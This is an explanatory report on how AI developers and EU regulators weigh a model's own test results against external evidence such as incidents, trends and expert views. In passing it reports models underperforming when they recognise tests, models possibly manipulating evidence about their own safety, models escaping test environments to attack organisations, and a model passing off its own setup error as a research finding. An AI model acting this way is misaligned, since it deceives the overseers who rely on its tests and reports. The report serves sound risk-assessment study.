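# Weighing external evidence against a model's own test results in AI risk judgments

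## What counts as external evidence, and why does it matter?

Before a company releases a new general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model that can write software and work through long tasks, it usually decides whether the model is safe enough, and regulators increasingly have a say. The severe harms at issue are help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, manipulation of large populations, and systems escaping their operators' control.

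Evidence about a new model's risks comes either from tests of that model or from external sources, such as research on other models, reports of real attacks, forecasts and expert opinion. The two often agree. But sometimes a model passes its tests while criminals are already using a comparable one, and the decision then depends on how much weight each kind of evidence deserves. There is no settled method for determining this. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists combining test results, usage data and incident reports among the field's unsolved problems.

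### Capability, propensity and risk

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, roughly defines a capability as what a model can do, and how well, under particular conditions. The conditions matter because a model that fails a task in one attempt may succeed with better tools and fifty attempts. A propensity is what a model tends to do. For example, the ability to write malicious code is a capability, while a tendency to insert it into users' programs unasked would be a propensity. When a criminal misuses a model, the model's propensities matter mainly because they affect how readily it refuses. They matter far more when the concern is that the model itself will act against its operators.

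ISO/IEC Guide 51, which underlies many product-safety standards, defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) apply that definition to AI in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. A test score measures neither probability nor severity. A model may be very good at finding flaws in software and still do no damage because only defenders have it. Touzet and colleagues therefore treat capability scores as inputs to a risk calculation, not as its output. Similarly, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes capabilities as "risk sources, not risks in themselves".

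*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that developers' published safety policies nevertheless rely mostly on capability thresholds, levels of ability set in advance at which a developer must add safeguards or hold a model back. Developers use capability because it is easier to evaluate than risk, although it is an imperfect proxy (*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024). *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) makes the same compromise for cybersecurity. It lists what a proper assessment would need, including the cost of adopting the tool and the balance of resources between attackers and defenders, but recommends capability level as a stand-in. Capability level is a reasonable trigger for taking a closer look, but it causes trouble when a developer treats a score under the threshold as a finding of low risk.

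### From a test score to a probability of harm

For cyberattacks, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, have written out the steps that lie between the score and the harm. They modelled nine types of attack and broke the yearly damage from each into four factors. If the factors are independent of one another, the expected damage is their product:

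expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

A hypothetical example shows why the other factors matter. Fifty criminal groups each try 20 attacks a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. That is 1,000 attempts, 20 successes and $10 million of damage a year. If a new model doubles the success rate to 4%, the damage doubles to $20 million. If the model also makes attacks easy enough that 150 more groups start, each as active and successful as the first fifty, the damage rises to $80 million, eight times the original. A test that measured the change in success rate perfectly would account for the doubling but miss the further fourfold increase from the new groups.

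Murray and colleagues first estimated each factor for a world with little or no AI use, drawing on threat intelligence, past cases and expert review. They then estimated how each factor would change if a model reached a given score on two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for hacking skill. Nine cybersecurity specialists supplied these estimates for one type of attack. To cover more types of attack, the team also prompted language models to act as experts, and one specialist checked the answers for implausible values. The estimated risk with late-2025 AI was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and no single factor drove the increase across them.

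The test score is therefore one input to this calculation, and the rest depends on judgement. The human specialists disagreed much more about the quantities (attackers, attempts, damage) than about the chance of success, partly because a probability cannot exceed one. Even so, the uncertainty was widest for factors that a test of the model barely measures. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures yet. Simply multiplying the factors also assumes that they are independent. Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models make this assumption and seldom have grounds for it. A tool that draws in novices, for example, would raise the number of attackers and might well lower their average success.

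Three large unknowns lie outside any test of the model. The first is how many attackers there are, what they want and what they can afford. The second is access, which depends on the developer's choices, such as whether strangers can open an account or download the model. The third is how well the likely targets protect themselves and whether defenders have the same tools as attackers. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models, lists release strategy, number of users and the balance between offence and defence as possible sources of risk alongside the model's abilities. A tester can record how often a model breaks into a simulated network with certain protections, but the simulation doesn't show how many hospitals run a network like it.

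Analysts also use external evidence before they run any tests. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, has analysts first ask who might misuse a model, why, and what the model would add to what they could already do. They use the answers to set a threshold, the capability level at which severe harm becomes significantly more likely, and then design tests for it. A finding that a model is below the threshold therefore depends on the threshold being in the right place, which is a claim about the world. If attackers need less help than the analysts assumed, a model can be accurately scored below the threshold and still make severe harm significantly more likely.

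### Two meanings of "external"

Model-specific results come from testing the model being judged, whether the developer or an outside evaluator ran the tests. External evidence is everything relevant that does not come from testing that model, including research, incidents, expert views, trends and the track record of deployed models. It is broader than the European Commission's "model-independent information", which covers only information relevant to several models.

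"External" can also refer to who did the work. Ziosi and colleagues classify the developer's own testing as internal information, and tests by outside evaluators as external information, along with usage data and incident reports. This classification is useful for questions about conflicts of interest. Reviewing studies of early AI audits, they describe "external" assessments in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope and could sometimes veto publication of bad results. Using an evaluator without those ties removes one good reason to doubt the results.

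Other reasons a test can be wrong remain when an outsider runs it. Some models perform below their ability when they recognise a test, and they can do this just as easily with an outsider as with their developer. Elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, training and repeated attempts, may also fall short for both teams, especially if the outsider has less time or shallower access. Two reassuring tests of the same model can therefore contain the same mistake. A police report that intruders used a similar model to break into a computer network also has weaknesses, but they are different ones, which is a large part of why the report is useful as a check.

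Most unclear cases can be classified by which model, if any, was tested. A trial of last year's model is a model-specific result for that model and external evidence about this year's. Reports that criminals are misusing the new model after its release are external because they don't come from tests. A trend line through other models' scores is also external, although it is built from test scores and has the same flaws.

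### What each kind can show

Only tests bear directly on the particular model. If a new training method has sharply improved some skill, tests are the most likely way to find out before release. Testers can also remove a model's safeguards, repeat a task hundreds of times and compare the results with those of an earlier version under the same conditions. They mainly learn whether an ability exists. Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop of 22 experts, conclude that benchmark results are poor measures of how likely or how consequential the use of that ability would be.

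Test results also depend heavily on which test the developer picks. Bengio and colleagues cite an AI system that placed in the top 3% of a 2025 hacking contest for high-school students and then failed every challenge in a professional one. Models with similar scores can still behave differently. In another study they cite, researchers trained language models to sound warmer, which made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores hardly changed.

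External evidence can show what happens when people use models against real targets. Bengio and colleagues report that in November 2025 an AI developer disclosed that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of an intrusion, with people stepping in only at the critical decisions. A benchmark score could not have shown that someone wanted to do this, had the access and got that far. Capability trends are also external evidence, and they give some idea of what the next model will do and what the current one may do once users have built better tools around it.

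External evidence rarely establishes what caused a harm or which model was responsible. A rise in recorded attacks may reflect help from AI, or only better detection. Public trackers of software vulnerabilities typically do not record whether AI was involved. Experts can weigh considerations that no dataset combines, such as whether would-be attackers lack skill or just the nerve to act, but Jackson and colleagues observe that experts struggle to give informed estimates without some data to start from. Experts who volunteer may also be more worried than those who don't, a possibility that *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises about its own panel of 272 experts.

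### The case of Model M

An invented example puts the two kinds of evidence side by side. A developer has finished Model M and wants to release it. These are the facts, all of them made up:

| Evidence | Kind | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| M scores below its developer's threshold on a cyberattack test | Model-specific | Whether M has the dangerous ability |
| Investigators have linked a rival model with similar scores to two reported intrusions | External | Whether models of about this level help real attackers |
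| A panel of experts is worried | External | Specialists' overall judgement |
| The trend in capabilities predicts that models will cross the threshold within months | External | How close M's generation is to the threshold |
| One controlled trial of an older model found no uplift | External | Whether an earlier model made people better attackers |

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. The dangerous ability the threshold is meant to detect is giving attackers serious help they would otherwise lack.

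The external evidence is mixed. The intrusions are the most vivid, but two reports leave open whether the attackers would have got in anyway and whether M resembles the rival in the ways that matter. The trial is the most carefully controlled item, but it concerns an older model. Taken literally, the trend is mildly reassuring about today because it puts the crossing in the future, but it leaves little margin if a test reads slightly low. The panel may have based its view on reading about the same two intrusions, in which case its worry adds less evidence than it seems to.

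Taken together, the external evidence suggests a 30% chance that M has the dangerous ability, not counting M's own score. Harm would also require attackers with access to M and targets that fail to stop them, so 30% is not the chance of an attack.

The developer can miss a danger by releasing M as harmless when it has the ability, or raise a false alarm by holding M back or adding heavy safeguards when it lacks the ability. If a developer had a hundred such models and went by the 30% alone, releasing them all would miss the danger in about 30 cases, and holding them all back would raise about 70 false alarms. The test is meant to sort the models better than either blanket rule, and its value depends heavily on its false-negative rate, the probability of a negative result when the dangerous ability is present.

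Overestimating a model's danger harms people, as does underestimating it. The skill that lets an attacker find a flaw also lets a defender find it first and repair it, so Bengio and colleagues warn that overly strict safeguards can hamper the people who protect networks. A developer can correct a false alarm by testing further and lifting the restrictions, but it may be unable to correct a missed danger if it has published the model for anyone to download. The two errors also harm different people. A developer that delays a release loses customers, perhaps to a less careful competitor, whereas an attack largely harms strangers. A company that judges its own model therefore has an ongoing incentive to find the reassuring evidence more convincing.

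## What do the law and company policies require?

A company that judges its own model has an incentive to believe reassuring test results, so it matters whether any rule limits how it weighs the evidence. The most detailed rules are in the EU, where the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe, large-scale risks. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to do this. The Commission says most of these developers have signed it, and its drafters expected the chapter to apply to only 5 to 15 companies. Each signatory must assess at least four risks: manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm.

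### Gathering evidence and designing tests

Signatories start with external evidence. Under Measure 2.1 of the chapter, they first list the risks their model could pose. They use model-independent information, what they know about this model and similar ones (including serious incidents and near misses), and anything relevant from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act for general-purpose models.

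The glossary defines model-independent information as information that is not tied to any one model and can help in assessing several. Measure 3.1 gives eight example methods for gathering it: web searches, literature reviews, market analyses of what other models can do, reviews of training data, analysis of past incidents, forecasts of general trends, expert interviews or panels, and surveys or consultations with the public. Reviews of training data do not quite fit the definition, because they usually concern one model. The definition also does not clearly cover an attack that criminals carried out with one particular rival model. The drafters closed most of that gap elsewhere by requiring developers to consider incidents involving "similar" models, though the developer has to judge which models are similar.

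The eight methods are only examples, and a developer may choose among them. The search need only be as broad and deep as is "appropriate" to the risk, so a developer could argue that a literature review and some web searches were enough. The rules for tests are much stricter. Tests must be accurate in their own setting, predict behaviour outside it and give the same results when others repeat them. Testers must have a relevant doctorate, have developed a recognised test or have about three years' experience, and the chapter gives 20 business days as a reasonable minimum for most tests. Outside evaluators must also test the model unless it is no riskier than one already assessed or no qualified evaluator can be found. The chapter sets no comparable standards for expert panels.

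Measure 3.2 does require developers to use external evidence in designing their tests, and an appendix requires them to elicit the model's capabilities at least as well as the relevant misusers could. Developers have to look outside the laboratory to learn what those misusers could achieve. If investigators find that criminals give models hacking tools and let them run for days, a test in which the model answers written questions without tools falls short of the standard, whatever the model scores.

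### From estimate to decision

Developers then model how each risk could lead to harm (Measure 3.3). They also estimate how probable and severe the harm would be (Measure 3.4), which requires more than capability scores. They may express the estimate as a probability distribution, a position on a grid of likelihood against impact, or a word such as "moderate".

Both measures require developers to "take into account" at least everything they gathered in the earlier steps. For the estimate, developers must also take into account what they know about serious incidents. But a developer can take a report of an intrusion into account and still give it almost no weight. The chapter doesn't set weights for the different kinds of evidence, rank them, or provide a rule for cases where they conflict. Two developers with identical evidence could rate the same risk "low" and "high", and both could comply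 if they used state-of-the-art methods and explained their reasoning.

Measure 4.1 ties the decision more closely to tests. To judge whether a risk is acceptable, developers define measurable tiers "in terms of model capabilities". The definitions may also include propensities or risk estimates. At least one tier must lie above the model's present level. A developer could therefore produce an alarming risk estimate for a model that has not reached the tier that would trigger stronger safeguards. The developer must still consider the estimate when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, but the chapter does not specify how much weight the estimate should get relative to the tier.

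Developers must also consider external evidence when they set the safety margin between the model and the limit. The margin has to allow for later improvements in capability, safeguards that fail, tests that did not draw out the model's full ability, and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", which is evidence about how far off earlier tests were.

The developer's choice of margin can decide whether a model counts as having reached a tier. Suppose a tier begins at a score of 50 and a new model scores 42. When testers re-ran the test on three earlier models with better tools, the scores rose by 4, 7 and 16 points. A developer that adds the average rise, 9, gets 51 and must treat the model as having reached the tier, while one that adds the median, 7, gets 49 and need not. The chapter requires an "appropriate" margin, and either developer could defend its figure.

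Under Measure 4.2, a developer may proceed only if it finds the model's risks acceptable. If it can reasonably foresee that they will soon become unacceptable, it must act before proceeding. A good score today is therefore not enough if the trend suggests that users will soon get much more out of the same model by giving it better tools.

The developer then explains its decision in a report to the AI Office. Measure 7.2 requires a detailed justification, including the margins, and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. Model M's developer, for example, could not cite only the low score. It would also have to consider the two intrusions involving the rival model, since that model has similar scores. It could still conclude that this evidence was too weak to matter and release M, but it would have to state what would change its conclusion, such as a third intrusion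 with clearer evidence.

### Does the Code favour tests?

Measure 7.3, which governs the rest of the developer's report, gives some support to the view that the rules favor a model's own test results over external evidence. Developers must hand over all relevant test results and explain how they ran and scored each test, how they elicited the model's abilities and how the scores compare with people's. They must also supply at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. The measure does not require them to list the incident reports they read, the experts they consulted or the studies they set aside.

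The omission of external evidence is less serious than it looks, because the list follows the word "including", which the glossary defines as introducing a minimum. The measure also covers the results of the whole risk analysis and any information needed to understand them, and gathering model-independent information is the first element of that analysis. A developer that left out an external finding its judgement depended on would struggle to show that it had complied. However, the AI Office may find external evidence harder to check than test results. Its staff can read raw samples from a test and form their own view, but they may have only the developer's summary of the external evidence.

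The chapter's precautionary recital does less to offset test results than its name suggests. Signatories recognise that precaution matters most where scientific data do not permit a complete assessment, and that they should therefore extrapolate from current rates of adoption and development when identifying risks. A steep trend can lead a developer to identify a risk, but nothing in the recital makes that trend outweigh a test result when the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable.

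Measure 7.6 gives external evidence more force by requiring a developer to update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification no longer holds. Examples of such grounds include serious incidents or near misses involving the model "or a similar model", and developments that undermine the tests' external validity, meaning how well their results predict what happens outside them. A developer could therefore have to update its report because a published study shows that a popular cyberattack test does little to predict real attacks, even without any new test of the model. The update includes a new risk assessment, but the developer conducts it and may reach the same conclusion as before.

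The nearest thing to a rule for conflicts between test results and external evidence is in an appendix. A developer can skip some duties, including outside testing, if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. The new model must score no higher than the old one on simple benchmarks, apart from minor differences that do not materially raise the risk. The developer must also have no other reasonable grounds to believe that the new model's risks are materially greater, so external evidence can rule out the exemption even when the benchmark scores meet the requirement. The developer can still release the model after a full assessment.

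In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that developers keep discretion over what counts as an adequate justification, and that many of their choices look technical but are judgements about which mistakes to risk. For example, when OpenAI measured the abilities of its GPT-6 Astra model, it counted refusals to carry out dangerous requests as successes. This made the tests less likely to miss an ability but more likely to report one the model lacked. Martino Lena finds the choice defensible, but notes that nothing obliged OpenAI to present it as a choice. She proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points at which developers make such judgements, so that officials could compare companies.

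She does not want regulators to set the standards themselves, and there are good reasons not to here. If incidents always outweighed tests, two ambiguous reports would block a model. The opposite rule would be worse, since it would discard the evidence most likely to expose a faulty test. But without a rule, a developer can decide how much each item counts after it has seen the score. Signatories must describe in advance how they will use their tiers, but a new signatory can finalize that description as late as two weeks before release, when many of the results will be in.

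### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models for its own evaluations, require corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

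The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of the most advanced models received extra questions about their risk duties. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that these questions covered how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The last two concern evidence from outside the developer's own testing.

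A second round of questions in October concerned two incidents from the summer. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), citing a Commission spokesperson, reports that officials asked how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected, and how the two companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. They also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Asking about changed practices comes close to asking how much weight the companies gave the incidents, but it leaves that weight up to them.

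The Commission had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic by 6 December. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that Bloomberg's sources expected investigations of both companies in December or January, while the Commission said only that it was assessing their replies. The AI Act exempts research, and legal experts doubt that it covers incidents during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. If these experts are right, the Commission will have less power over what developers do with some of the most informative evidence about their unreleased models.

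The AI Office also needs its own evidence to question a developer's weighting. When the Code appeared, its chairs and vice-chairs warned that nobody at the Office was assigned to follow frontier AI developments. That has improved somewhat. In November 2026 officials presented a review of new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to the Act's advisory forum. In an open letter that Uuk also describes, campaigners and researchers complain that the most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify evaluation results independently. Such verification would catch a badly run test but would not settle disagreements over how much weight to give a well-run one.

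### Company policies and American law

Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, July version) formally counts some external evidence toward its threshold for AI that automates research. Anthropic can find that a model has reached this threshold if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It can also do so if AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, and automation plausibly explains much of the change.

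The second route depends on a trend across models, which testing a single model can't establish. In Anthropic's example, developers use three times as much computing power in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. Doubling that pace would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Anthropic compares the current pace with the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest pace it has seen sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. It then has to judge whether automation or something else, such as more staff or computing power, caused the change.

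Another threshold concerns AI systems that could sabotage the work of the organisations using them. Whether a system meets it depends partly on how heavily people rely on the system and what sensitive material it can reach, which capability tests do not measure. For the research threshold, Anthropic also recommends that developers examine whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence about their own safety. That possibility is a reason to distrust some test results, and equally a reason to distrust external research that AI systems helped to write.

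The policy is less definite about tests than earlier versions. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it asks developers for a strong argument that their models are safe. Developers can therefore use every kind of evidence, but Anthropic concedes that their ideas of a good risk assessment may differ greatly as a result. When it assessed a model in February 2026, the company had already found that ruling out a research threshold took judgements "more subjective than we would like", according to its record of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026).

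Evidence about competitors can also loosen the limits. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that the first version of the policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Since February 2026 Anthropic has separated what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, arguing that a careful developer's pause could leave the least careful ones to set the pace. The argument has some force if rivals would release equally dangerous models anyway. But a developer is poorly placed to judge impartially whether they would, since believing so also favours releasing its own model.

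Anthropic makes the final judgement itself, with some outside checks. It aims to have independent reviewers examine its published risk reports. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has been able to request such a review and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

OpenAI organises its policy more firmly around capability. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas in which new abilities could lead to severe harm. In May 2026 the company added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices fit the EU Code and Californian law, but OpenAI (2026) describes the earlier framework as still the foundation. The newer document follows the Code's sequence from identifying risks to deciding whether they are acceptable, uses tiers for the same four risks, and has separate sections on input from external experts and on who is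 responsible for managing risk. In practice, OpenAI used both test results and expert assessments when it decided that it could not rule out a "critical" level of hacking ability in an upcoming model (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI, 2026). The company made that decision itself, within days of the results.

In Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on its approach to safety, external evidence mainly helps analysts set the thresholds. New evidence about attackers would then be a reason to move a threshold, even if the model's score stayed the same.

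California's and New York's AI safety laws don't specify how developers should weigh a model's test results against other evidence. Both are mainly disclosure laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. GovAI notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for both statutes, which may be why the statutes have the same gap as the frameworks.

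## How much does a reassuring test result show?

Neither the law nor company policy sets how much a good test result should count, so a developer has to work that out from the test itself. Similarly, a clear medical scan gives little reassurance if that type of scan often misses the disease.

### Missed dangers and false alarms

When testers check a model for a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a practice network, the model passes if it scores below the capability threshold. This is a reassuring negative result, like a scan that finds no tumour.

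Such a test has a false-negative rate, the probability that a dangerous model passes, and a false-positive rate, the probability that a model without the dangerous ability fails. The test's power is the probability that a dangerous model fails, which equals one minus the false-negative rate.

Of every 100 models like Model M, 30 have the dangerous ability. A test with a false-negative rate of 10% would pass 3 of those 30, and a test with a rate of 60% would pass 18. Suppose both tests also have a false-positive rate of 10%, so that harmless models pass 90% of the time. On the better test, a harmless model is nine times as likely to pass as a dangerous one, so a pass is strong evidence of safety. On the worse test, it is only one and a half times as likely. If the false-negative rate reached 90%, dangerous and harmless models would pass equally often, and a pass would be no evidence of safety,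 however carefully the testers ran the test. Bayes' rule turns these rates into a probability that a model that passed is dangerous.

A developer can miss fewer dangerous models by lowering the test score at which a model counts as dangerous, but then more harmless models fail. OpenAI made the same tradeoff when it counted GPT-6 Astra's refusals as successes, since this can raise a model's score above what it actually achieved.

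Hospitals can measure a scan's false-negative rate by scanning patients whose disease a biopsy has already confirmed. AI developers have few models whose dangerous abilities have been confirmed by other means, and those are usually old. So a developer mostly has to judge the rate indirectly, by looking for reasons a test might miss an ability. One reason is chance, which developers can reduce by running the test more times. Repetition doesn't fix most of the others. For example, if testers give the model too little computing time on every run, they will keep getting the same wrong answer.

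### Weak elicitation

A low score can reflect how the testers ran the model rather than what it can do. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI research, argues that a claim about an ability is only a claim about a test configuration unless the testers explain how they drew out that ability.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute measured how much the configuration matters. They ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks. They raised the budget of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, from the usual limit to between 5 and 30 million per attempt. They also let the model submit an answer, think again and submit another, up to 999 times. The table gives the average gains in percentage points.

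| Benchmark | Subject | Usual token budget | Expanded budget | Gain from larger budget | Gain from repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
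| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The two kinds of gain overlap, so they can't be added together. The budget gains on the first two benchmarks also varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. Still, no single correction would work for every test. A larger budget hardly helped in software engineering, where testers already allow a large one, but it helped a lot in mathematics.

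The hacking results matter more for safety. McFadyen and colleagues reanalysed tests in which ten models attempted 71 exercises, each of which ends when the model finds a string of text hidden in a computer system. All ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. On a longer exercise, a simulated 32-step attack on a network, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. Models counted as still improving if they gained as little as one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. Even so, a developer who stops testing while a model is still improving knows only a minimum for its ability, and the model's full ability could be above the threshold even if that minimum is below it.

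The remaining two models on the network exercise had levelled off. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so after completing most of the steps. The older Sonnet 4.5 seemed to have reached the limit of its ability, since more tokens did not help it. A low score on a curve that has levelled off is much better evidence of inability than the same score on one that is still rising. It's still not conclusive, because McFadyen and colleagues used deliberately simple methods, and better tools might have raised the score further.

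The evidence mostly suggests that stronger models need more computing time to show what they can do. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while most of the later ones kept improving as the computing budget grew. If a developer uses the same test and budget for each new generation, its false-negative rate may therefore rise.

The number of attempts testers should allow depends on who might misuse the model. McFadyen and colleagues gave full credit if any of a model's answers was right. That is fair for hacking, where an attacker finds out at once whether the break-in worked, but too generous for a novice following laboratory instructions, who may be unable to tell which of a dozen answers is correct. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. Feedback also affected scores on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated answers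 added 25 points when the model learned after each one whether it was right, and 9 points when it did not.

Tools can matter even more than time. Developers surround a model with software, often called a scaffold, that gives it instructions, lets it run programs and keeps track of its work. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites an earlier study in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 fixed 33% of a set of software bugs with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation. If the threshold for danger had been 50%, the model would have been judged safe in the first case and dangerous in the second. The study tested one older model on one benchmark, so nobody should treat the 29-point gap as a standard allowance.

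A developer who doubts its own low score might compare it with published research, but published tests are often weak too. *Frontier Lag* covered 4,766 papers. According to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, the median paper was 10.85 points behind the best AI of its time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. Agreement between a weak in-house test and weak published tests is therefore little reassurance.

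### Saturation

Some models do so well on a test that their developers can no longer use it to rule out a danger. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. A perfect score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, because the tasks may be much easier than a real attack.

Saturation can also falsely reassure a developer that uses the test to compare models. Suppose last year's model scored 99% and caused no trouble, and this year's model also scores 99%. The developer could report that hacking ability has not increased, even though both models are too capable for the test to measure any increase.

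When a model reaches the limits of a benchmark, reassurance has to come from harder tests, trials with people, expert judgement or outside evidence. For example, once Claude Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the limits of its research automation benchmarks, Anthropic relied mainly on staff impressions and an employee survey (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026).

Developers can build harder tests, but those may not stay hard for long. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best models went in six months from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90% of their games at the basic difficulty. The game already has harder settings, but a new safety test can easily take months to design and check, so a developer that waits until the old one is saturated may have no replacement when it has to decide on a release.

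### Scores and real work

Even a well-run, unsaturated test can be a poor guide to how a model performs outside it. The research group Epoch AI, which maintains the index of benchmarks, has compared models' scores with their performance on its staff's work.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give several reasons why benchmark scores might differ from performance on real work. Benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on a benchmark. To compare the two, they gave six models 11 tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing charts and planning research projects, and graded the results by the criteria they apply to colleagues. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average, at 65%. By Epoch's standards that is a failure, because a manager would have rejected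 every piece of that work or sent it back for revision.

One of the failures was a case of weak elicitation. When asked to run a small experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what those models could do.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that again none of six models met the standard for an employee. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the benchmark index, but on Epoch's work GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. In October, similarly, GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Fable 5.1 on the index but only level with it at the work.

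This is a small comparison, and one organisation chose the tasks and graded the answers. If the November round had 11 equally weighted tasks, as October's did, a model would gain about 18 points on its rival by doing perfectly on two tasks that the rival failed completely. Drafting research articles is also very different from attacking a hospital's computers. These benchmarks made models look more capable than they were, which in a safety test would cause false alarms rather than missed dangers.

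The large difference in error between two models with the same score should worry developers. Epoch's results suggest that models with equal benchmark scores can have quite unequal ability in practice. A common argument for release is that a new model scores no higher than one already on the market that has done no visible harm, and the EU Code's exemption for models that are "similarly safe or safer" relies partly on such a comparison. This argument needs more support than the scores give it.

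A test may also fail to predict behaviour because the model treats it as a test. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that current models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of behavioural tests.

### What zero failures means

Developers also test for misbehaviour, such as deceiving users or going beyond what the user has authorised. The reassuring result in these tests is zero observed cases, which people tend to take to mean that the model never misbehaves.

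The rule of three gives a quick limit on what zero can mean. If a failure really happens at a rate *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, then the chance of seeing none in *n* trials is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Statisticians usually reject any rate that would make the observed result less than 5% likely. The chance of a clean record over *n* trials at rate *p* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which for small rates falls to 5% when *n* × *p* is about 3. The highest rate compatible with a clean record is therefore about 3 divided by the number of trials. With 300 clean trials it is about 1%, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is 0.049.

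| Trials with no failure | Highest plausible rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | About 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | About 0.0001% | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be zero. But a popular model may handle millions of conversations, and to show that a failure occurs less than once in a million, a developer needs about 3 million trials without a failure. For many dangerous behaviours, nobody could set up that many realistic trials.

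The same arithmetic applies to abilities. If a model fails all 300 attempts to break into a test system, its true success rate could still be 1 in 100. At that rate, a criminal who makes 300 attempts with the model would have a 95% chance of getting in at least once.

Even the 1% limit on the failure rate depends on generous assumptions. The trials have to be independent. If the question is which situations set off a failure, running 30 prompts ten times each may give closer to 30 independent trials than 300. The trials also have to resemble actual use. An attacker looks for prompts that work, and the limit doesn't apply to someone who finds one and keeps using it.

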